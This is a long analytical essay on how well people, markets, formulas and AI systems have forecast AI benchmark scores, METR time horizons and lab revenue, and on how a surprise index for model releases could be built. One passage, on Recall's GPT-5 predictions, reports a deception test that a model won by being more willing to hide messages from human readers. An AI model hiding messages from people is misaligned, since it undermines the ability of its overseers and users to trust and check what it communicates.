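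The late respondents may have overshot because they extrapolated from o3's score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation. The organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3's best score was about 18.7%, roughly five points lower.

Something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents expected a score near 90%, arguing that the best score was already about 72% and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly from there. But the 72% was the o3 score, which the survey's rules excluded. Under those rules, the best score rose only from 55% to 62% in December 2024, according to Binksmith and colleagues. Other respondents started from 55%, so the wrong baseline can't explain the whole overestimate. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too high, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, as the AI Futures Project later noted.

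Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling. The many models it had tested on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so impossible or faulty tasks did not explain most of the gap between 80.9% and 88%. The shortfall may be random, and Epoch AI did not think forecasters as a group should change much because of it.

Answering late also seems to have helped people in the ranking. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came eighth among the 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 was announced, but 41st among all 413. This implies that 33 of the top 41 (80%) answered after the announcement, compared with 67% of the whole field. An index that ranks forecasters would have to compare people who answered at about the same time, or it would favor those who waited.

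On three of the five benchmarks, about 86% or 87% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result, so most people had left enough room for error. The share was lower on Cybench and FrontierMath. These shares are a rough guide because each benchmark produced only one result, and a single odd outcome would make many forecasters look overconfident at once. Only 111 to 149 people gave valid intervals for each question.

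### Why the revenue forecast was so low

Revenue was the largest miss of the 2025 survey. The three companies' combined annualised revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, or $14.4 billion above it, and only 58% of the 80% intervals extended that high. The dollar difference can't be averaged with surprises measured in percentage points, and the ratio is probably more useful for something that can multiply several times in a year.

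Part of the error came from the survey's baseline, which put the companies' combined annualised revenue at $4.7 billion based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, OpenAI's revenue was around $5.5 billion and Anthropic's around $0.9 billion, or about $6.4 billion in total. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the December figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which Epoch AI points out is still far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Most of the surprise therefore came from revenue growing faster than respondents expected, about 4.8-fold from the December baseline.

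Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, as Cotra did, but this probably wasn't the main cause. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that people left on this question. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly to the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify.

The survey's background notes gave respondents reason to forecast higher revenue. The notes cited OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for all of 2025, which, as AI Digest pointed out to respondents, implied an even higher annualised figure by December. The median forecast of $16 billion for all three companies left little room for the other two. Even this unusually optimistic group of forecasters seems to have discounted OpenAI's projection. By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's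 most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%.

### What people expected of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, closing it on 25 January. According to the AI Futures Project, it covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up people's work. The organisers do not appear to have published the median forecasts as of December 2026, so nobody can compare them with the results until they are published and the year ends. Until then, the partial substitutes are prediction markets that copy some of the survey's questions, Cotra's own forecasts from January, and the LEAP panel's forecasts.

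The 2026 survey relies less on single benchmarks than the 2025 survey did. It includes a question about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies this question. Early in the year, its 24 traders' odds implied a median of about 172, slightly above Cotra's forecast of 169.

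Another question asks how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling. Whenever a model sets a new record, the organisers take all the record-setting models of the previous twelve months and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. The doubling time is:

Doubling time = ln 2 ÷ slope of the line

If the longest time horizon rose steadily from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours in a year, it would grow 3.94-fold, or double 1.98 times, giving a doubling time of about 6.1 months. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months. One trader had calculated 3.7 months for the year before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so the market expected the recent pace to roughly continue. Because a shorter doubling time means faster progress, an index would have to reverse the sign of this surprise.

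Fitting a line prevents one lucky measurement in December from determining the doubling time. But it also means that forecasters have to predict the path of progress as well as the final time horizon. Two years that begin and end at the same values can have different doubling times if most of the progress came early in one and late in the other.

A third question concerns FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. The best score in December 2025 was 18.8%, according to Manifold. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median of about 64% when it had 24 traders and about 68% later, when it had 33. The traders therefore expected the score to more than triple within a year.

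Several forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. In her January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected about 80% on the original FrontierMath problems by the end of the year, but the best score had reached 94% by September. LEAP's forecasts were even further below the results. Todd predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best model had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

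LEAP's forecasters also had trouble with time horizons, even when they answered late. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the best figure was 1.5 hours, they predicted the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR added a preview of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, on 8 May, while the survey was still running. Todd thinks that AI had already reached three hours in April.

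Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group in that survey. They expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given the rapid outcomes much less probability than experts did. An index that always favored one group's forecasts would rely on a difference that has not been stable.

Revenue seems to have grown faster than expected again, though by a smaller margin. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra predicted $110 billion for those two and xAI, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies and thinks this may prove too high.

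Todd gives two reasons why his earlier forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. When scores are low, a jump from 2% to 4% is more like one from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%, because the score doubles in both cases. The advice to extrapolate the trend is therefore incomplete, since two people can follow it and get very different numbers, depending on when they start the trend and whether they measure progress in percentage points or in multiples.

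Some of the largest forecasting errors outside these contests have also been about mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

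### The best score by a given date

Most of these contests asked for the highest score that any model would reach by a deadline. These questions are convenient because they always have an answer, and forecasters don't need to know which models the labs will release. But the answer depends on when results are published as well as on how good the models are, as the timing of the Minerva paper shows. Prieto looked for similar cases among the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament and found none in which a last-minute paper had made the difference. Such cases are probably uncommon, but a single one can dominate a contest with only two benchmark questions.

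The highest published score also depends on which models someone has tested. For the 2025 survey, the organisers resolved the RE-Bench question using Gemini 3 Pro's result on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had evaluated them. The median forecast of 1.1 almost exactly matched the highest published score, but it may have been lower than what models could achieve. If the question had asked only about Gemini 3 Pro, the missing scores for the other two models would not have mattered.

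Tests can change before the deadline too. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. Respondents in January were therefore predicting a score on a somewhat different test from the one used to settle the question. A forecast made a few weeks before a release would have less time to go out of date this way.

In the AI Digest surveys, a result also counts only if it cost no more than paying people to do the same work. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems that would cost $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $100 for people to solve, and a model solves six. The organisers add up the costs of the six cheapest problems, which come to $210. For each of the four problems that the model failed, they add $60, the highest cost among those six, for another $240. The spending limit is therefore $450.

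This rule prevents a lab from setting a record by spending an enormous amount on computing, but it requires information that outsiders may not have. The 2025 survey listed OpenAI's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because the organisers had to guess what the run had cost. For the 2026 questions, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision. He may adjust a score if a model had probably seen the test questions in training, and he may include a model that was released in 2026 but tested later. This discretion is reasonable for an annual survey, but in an index that people follow closely, it could lead two careful judges to record different surprises from the same release.

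The contests may differ most in who made the forecasts. Steinhardt's superforecasters had a record of accuracy in other fields, Metaculus attracted people with prizes, and the 2022 tournament brought together selected experts and superforecasters. Most respondents to the 2025 survey followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast. Their small errors on benchmarks may mean that forecasting has improved since 2021, or that progress in 2025 happened to match optimists' expectations. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But 90% of respondents expected it by 2040, so the comparison included few real sceptics.

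## How accurate are forecasts made shortly before a model is released?

Hardly anyone has collected forecasts in the weeks before a model's release and then compared them with its scores. Recall's exercise on GPT-5 comes closest, but it is weak evidence of how well people can forecast. Forecasts of METR's time horizon, which several groups made during 2026 while new models were coming out, are better evidence. Statistical formulas and AI systems can also produce a forecast on any date, and some have done about as well as people.

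### What Recall's users predicted

Recall, a commercial network, collected 7.8 million predictions about GPT-5 from about 158,000 users, or roughly 49 each. The predictions covered eight skills, including JavaScript coding, summarising documents, persuasion and following an instruction not to use em dashes.

GPT-5's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it won. It ignores the margin, so a model that beat every other model by one point on every test would have the same 100% win rate as one that beat them all by fifty points. The win rate also depends on which models are included, and adding a few old, weak ones would raise it without any change in GPT-5.

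The expected win rate is also hard to interpret. If each prediction was a choice of winner, the 72% is the share of choices that went to GPT-5 rather than a probability. If every user correctly believed that GPT-5 had a 60% chance of winning each comparison, they would all pick it every time, and the "expected" win rate would be 100%.

If the eight skills counted equally, the deception test explains nearly all of the shortfall of about 6.6 points, although Recall describes the shortfall as systematic overestimation across domains. GPT-5 won 24.4% of the time on that test, so it must have averaged about 72% on the other seven, almost exactly what users expected. A model won the deception test by being more willing to hide messages from human readers. Users seem to have assumed that a more capable model would also be more deceptive, and Recall asks whether fear shaped their forecasts.

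Recall gives 95% intervals of 72.1–72.7% for the expected win rate and 65.5–66.1% for the actual one. These intervals are narrow because there were so many predictions and comparisons. They don't indicate how accurate the same crowd would be about the next model, and more predictions about GPT-5 wouldn't change that.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a longer record. METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula for the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is p:

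Time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4. For example, a model with h = 16 hours (two working days) and β = 0.84 has an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours (one morning).

Progress in 2025 fell short of forecasts of a sudden acceleration. In August that year, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

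On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because the recent pace might have been faster.

Two other forecasts from early 2026 were close to hers. A commenter on Manifold's market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* reported an informal poll of METR's staff. Ten people gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours, and twelve gave 68% that it would pass 16 hours. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. The market's prices implied a median of about 20 hours.

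Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who was by then working at METR, abandoned her forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was persuaded more by the raw results, which showed that Opus 4.6 had at least some success on 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take people longer than eight hours. She guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

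METR published new measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecasts compare with the result as follows:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made | Median | Result as a multiple of the forecast |
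|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders | by February | about 20 hours | 2.0 |
| METR staff | by February | about 22 hours | 1.8 |
| Cotra | 14 January | 24 hours | 1.7 |
| Cotra, revised | 5 March | over 100 hours | under 0.4 |

The early forecasts were too low by a factor of nearly two. The result falls at about Cotra's 80th percentile, which is an ordinary miss for a single forecast. Her March revision was in the right direction but has so far proved much too large. Newer models may still raise the record before the year ends, though at the current pace probably not to 100 hours in one month.

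The three early forecasts were so similar that combining them would not have improved accuracy. Cotra, the METR staff and the traders all extrapolated from the same few measurements, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

### The expert panel and the 80% horizon

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger than any of these groups, and its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. 264 of the experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026, so researchers can compare each person's forecasts over time.

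In the eighth wave, the panel's median forecasts for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. During the three-week survey, with more than seven months of the year left, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was above the public's median, 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

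The panel expected its starting figure of 1.5 hours to double by the end of the year, and METR recorded that doubling before the survey closed. The forecasts now look much too low. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon could be seven or eight hours if the ratio between its two horizons is about the same as Mythos Preview's, but this is a guess rather than a measurement. The panel did not expect a model to reach eight hours until 2030.

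The Institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel as of December 2026. Until it does, the panel's main advantages for an index are its size and monthly schedule. But even a monthly survey can be too slow, because a forecast that takes three weeks to collect may be out of date before the last answers arrive.

### Uncertainty in the measured result

METR's estimates have become less reliable as models have improved, so surprises calculated from them are less reliable too. From May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite had too few long tasks, and METR had timed people on few of them. When METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

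On 3 March, METR also corrected a mistake in its software, which had been adding a penalty to the curve-fitting instead of finding the best fit. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A forecast of 13 hours would have gone from too low in February to too high in March.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. For a 40-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours, which contains all three early forecasts and comes close to Cotra's revised one. The doubling time is therefore safer to forecast than a single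 model's horizon.

Because time horizons grow exponentially, forecast misses are better measured in doublings than in hours, but doublings are not equally difficult everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of task length, so a miss of one doubling should mean about the same at 10 hours as at 20, provided that this pattern still holds for METR's newest tasks.

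Those tasks differ from the ones forecasters had in mind. METR's November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), acknowledges in its full title that measurement is also becoming harder. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Cotra had expected new tasks but chose not to adjust for them. The METR staff poll applied only if METR still reported something like its current measure, and respondents put the chance of a clear answer at roughly 60%.

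METR's figures also appear some time after a model's release. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and comparing METR's update log with release dates shows that the wait is often longer:

| Model | Released | METR's result | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April | 36 |
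| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February | 77 |

Some models never get a time-horizon result, and others get one only after months. After its May update, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. An index that used time horizons would have gaps, but the delay would let organisers collect forecasts after a release, when everyone knows that the model exists, and before the result. Those forecasters would already have seen the lab's own scores, so their surprises would not be comparable with those from pre-release forecasts.

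### Prediction markets

A prediction market updates its forecast whenever someone trades, without the need for a survey. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

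Prediction markets on AI scores are small. Manifold's market on the 2026 time horizon had 30 traders and a total volume of about 9,000 mana, the site's play currency. One user placed a standing order for 10,000 mana, more than the market's total volume. Manifold's markets on the Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath Tier 4 each had a few dozen traders at most.

With so few traders, related markets can give inconsistent forecasts without anyone correcting them. Manifold's market on METR's doubling time implied about 3.9 months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 41 hours in a year, twice the figure implied by the other market. The prices may date from different weeks, and the doubling-time question uses a fitted line instead of the final value, but neither seems enough to explain a twofold difference. The doubling-time market's forecast was close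 to METR's 3.6 months, so accuracy here depended more on which question was asked than on who was forecasting.

Larger markets would need people who want to trade on benchmark scores, and the most willing traders may be those who already know the results.

### Statistical forecasts

A formula takes almost no effort to run and can produce an expected score for any release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six formulas. Two predict a benchmark score directly, one from the model's release date and the other from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it to a score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that captures most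 of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

The version that uses release dates and Elo ratings has two steps:

Rating = c × release date + d

Score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. The method fits c, d, e and f to past data. The first line uses only models that were the best of their time, and the second uses all models.

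Pimpale and colleagues tested the six methods on 38 existing models by fitting each to older models and predicting newer ones. These are the typical errors for leading models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are one of the few guides to how accurate a forecast might be shortly before a release. However, they come from a small number of leading models on older question-and-answer benchmarks, and an error of 8 to 12 points is about as large as many of the surprises an index is meant to detect.

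In early 2025 the team used the version with release dates and Elo ratings to forecast three harder benchmarks for January 2026. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had just predicted the same benchmarks for the end of 2025, so the two can be compared:

| Benchmark | Formula | Survey median | Result | Formula's surprise | Survey's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −6.1 | −7.1 |
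| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | +16 | +20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.03 |

The formula was slightly more accurate than the median forecast of several hundred people on two benchmarks and much less accurate on the third. The RE-Bench comparison is slightly unfair because the formula could use only scores from METR, which had not tried hard to get the best out of the models, while the survey asked for the best published result. For the other two benchmarks, the team made separate forecasts for a simple test setup and for the best setups on public leaderboards. The table shows the leaderboard forecasts. With the simple setup, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 54%.

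Epoch AI suggested that the survey's respondents underestimated the Cybench result because many expected labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The formula doesn't account for what labs want to publish, but its forecast was still 16 points too low. This suggests that faster progress or better test setups were the larger cause. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that people had so far put far less effort into getting high scores on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified.

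The formula also shares a weakness with human forecasters, because both rely on evidence from an earlier kind of model. The team warned that most of its data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, and that models trained to reason at length before answering might progress faster.

### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has since measured that change on its Capabilities Index, where the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length and by 14 points a year among those that do. The 14-point figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026.

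Epoch AI publishes the value of this line for each week, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For 31 December 2026 the value is 169.9, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.3. Cotra's forecast of 169 and the 172 implied by Manifold's traders are both within that interval. Both are also close to the line's value, so human judgment seems to have added little here.

This line could almost serve as the consensus forecast for an index, because it gives an expected score and a typical error for any date. But it applies only to models that set a record, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.6 when the line was at 163.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in February, when the line was at 157.7. An index that compared every flagship model with this line would show mostly negative surprises, because most flagships don't set a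 record. Fitting a separate line for each lab would avoid this, though each line would be based on fewer models.

The index's scale can also shift. Cotra put the top score in January at 154, for Gemini 3 Pro. In data from September, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores 155.1. A one-point shift is well inside the prediction interval, but it equals nearly a month of progress. Organisers would need to save a copy of the scale with each forecast.

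By 13 August no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June, and the record was two points below the line. The record has risen since then. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts those two newer models at the top of the index. None of the six models she tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's work met the company's standard for its own employees, so even an accurate forecast of the index would leave much unknown about a new model's usefulness.

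### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can also estimate a test score from a description of the test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRECOG, a collection built from 2,290 results in published papers. Each entry describes a task and how the researchers ran it, with the dataset's name and all results removed. A forecaster uses the description to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

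Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language or machine learning, each predicted 20 scores. They missed by 19.6 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by 13.6 on the same 140 items. Guessing the average score every time would have missed by 21.7 points, so the specialists did only slightly better than a guess made with no information about the task.

GPT-5 did about equally well on results too new to be in its training data. With web search, its average error was 14 points on 79 results from new papers from September 2025. In the main collection, its average error fell to 9.9 points on its most confident predictions.

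PRECOG tests predictions of how a known model, mostly GPT-4 or GPT-4o, will do on an unfamiliar test. An index would face the reverse problem, because before a release forecasters know the test and its past scores but not the new model. PRECOG therefore shows that AI systems could supply a first forecast for a new benchmark with no history, but not that they can predict the next model's improvement. Park and colleagues also found that GPT-5's built-in web search often returned the papers that contained the answers. An AI forecaster with web access could find a leaked score in the same way, so organisers would have to keep a record of what it read.

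In 2026, people disagreed about whether AI systems could forecast as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench is a continuing contest that takes half its questions from prediction platforms and generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic series. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not establish it.

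Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, while the machines had kept improving. The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed this as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A separate criticism matters more for AI benchmark scores. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both did significantly better before the correction.

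ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Those models had no search tools, so stronger systems might do much better. But most questions about benchmark results have no market, or one with only a few dozen traders, so an AI forecaster that relies on a good market price would lose most of its advantage on them.

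Metaculus runs a more current comparison of human and AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revises his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind after AI systems took five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with a company that builds such systems.

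The results from Forecasting Research Institute and Wilson make it plausible that AI systems forecast general questions about as well as people do. Neither contest separately tested forecasts of AI benchmark scores, so the claim that AI systems could predict those scores as well as people is an extrapolation.

### A cheap and regular consensus

Models are released too often for any expert panel to forecast them all. Epoch AI's data include 17 models released between 1 July and 13 August 2026, or one every two or three days. Labs also seldom give much notice.

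Only a formula could already cover every release at almost no cost. It could give an expected score and a typical error for each benchmark as soon as a lab named a model, and anyone could check the calculation. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, it would have been at least as accurate as the 2025 survey. Its weakness is that it measures departures from a trend rather than from what informed people expected, which is what economists' indices measure. Even if everyone expected a new training method to break the trend, the formula would still record a large surprise.

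A small team of AI forecasters could supply that missing judgment, since it can read the latest news and answer within a day. The organisers would have to choose the systems by their record, because in Metaculus's contest a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the team of ten did. The AI team could start from the formula's forecast instead of a market price, and the organisers could soon tell from its record whether its changes made the forecasts better or worse.

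People could then concentrate on the releases that matter most. The 13 record-setting models came out seven or eight weeks apart on average, which is a manageable schedule for a panel of forecasters. DellaVigna and colleagues considered 15 to 30 forecasters enough for a stable average. The Social Science Prediction Platform has paid each member of its panel $200 for six months, and at that rate thirty people would cost $12,000 a year.

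## How would a surprise index for model releases be calculated?

An index for model releases could use the same basic formula as Citi's index. But most AI test scores are percentages, which distort surprises near 0% and 100%, and few benchmarks last long enough to show how large a typical surprise is. Most of the work is deciding exactly which score the forecasters are predicting, which the organisers have to do before they calculate anything.

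### Choosing the tests and the rules

A test belongs in the index only if its scores could still be well above or below what forecasters expect. That rules out FrontierMath, now that the best score is above 90%. An outside organisation should run the test soon after each release, and forecasters need scores from earlier models. The organisers should also avoid counting a result twice. The Epoch Capabilities Index already combines 37 benchmarks, so including one of them alongside it would give that benchmark extra weight.

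It also helps to use several evaluators. Costa (2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*) audited a sample of the public record of AI progress up to 12 August 2026 and found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore affect most of those results at once.

Costa treats a score as the result of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget, the judge that marks the answers, and the date. The same model can therefore get a different score if any of the other factors changes. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that the software around a model mattered as much as the model's ability.

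FrontierMath's test setup changed while people were forecasting its scores. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, on 13 November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) because more and more models were running out. AI Digest's respondents had forecast the end-of-2025 scores ten months earlier and could not have known about the larger limit.

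Technical faults can affect a score as much as the budget does. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, connection errors kept the model from finishing three of them. After at least ten retries, Epoch AI marked all three as wrong. The model scored 19%, and solving those three problems could have raised its score by up to six points.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a different response to the same kind of fault. Epoch's software kept timing out with GPT-5.2 Pro, so staff ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored 31%, against a previous record of 19%. A forecaster who had predicted 20% for the standard setup could fairly object to being judged on that run.

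The number of attempts allowed can differ between tests for good reasons. AI Digest's survey allowed one attempt per problem on SWE-bench Verified, because working engineers usually can't see the tests that mark their solutions. It allowed ten on Cybench, according to Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, because hacking competitions generally let human teams submit more than one answer.

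A resolution rule for Tern, the imaginary model from the earlier example, might read:

> Forecasters predict Tern's score on the private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 2, at the highest reasoning setting available to customers on release day. Epoch AI runs the test with its standard software and a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem. The first score it publishes within 60 days counts. If technical faults affect more than 2% of the problems, resolution is delayed until a rerun. If Epoch AI replaces version 2 before testing Tern, the question is void.

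Some existing rules leave more to judgment. If Epoch AI changes how it calculates its Capabilities Index during 2026, Manifold will use the latest official scores. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person settling the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. This allows the question to be settled despite a change in method, but forecasters then have to predict the adjustment as well as the score.

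### Collecting and combining forecasts

Each forecaster should give a range of possible scores with probabilities, not just one number. The 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles are enough. The organisers would have to require them, because they were optional in the 2025 survey and only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid 80% interval.

The entry form should also show which scores are possible. Epoch AI found that some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the benchmark's seven tasks. They had probably not considered that there was a limit.

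A median works well for the central forecast because a few extreme answers barely move it, but it works less well for the range. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was roughly 10% among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3's score and roughly 50% among those who answered later. Taking the midpoint of the two groups' percentiles could produce a fairly narrow range around 30%, a score that few people in either group expected. Averaging the probabilities people give to each possible score would keep both groups' views and produce a suitably wide range.

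Any formula published alongside the panel's forecast would have to start from release dates rather than training compute, because Costa found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models in the audit, including every closed model from 2026.

### Freezing forecasts when the release date is unknown

Forecasts have to be frozen before anyone publishes a result. The survey's median forecast for Cybench, frozen in January 2025, was 62%. The actual score was 82%, so the surprise is +20 points. Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* but let forecasters keep updating their answers, and by the end they could look up the published scores. The latest estimate there, from nine forecasters, is 82.6%, which gives a surprise of −0.6 points.

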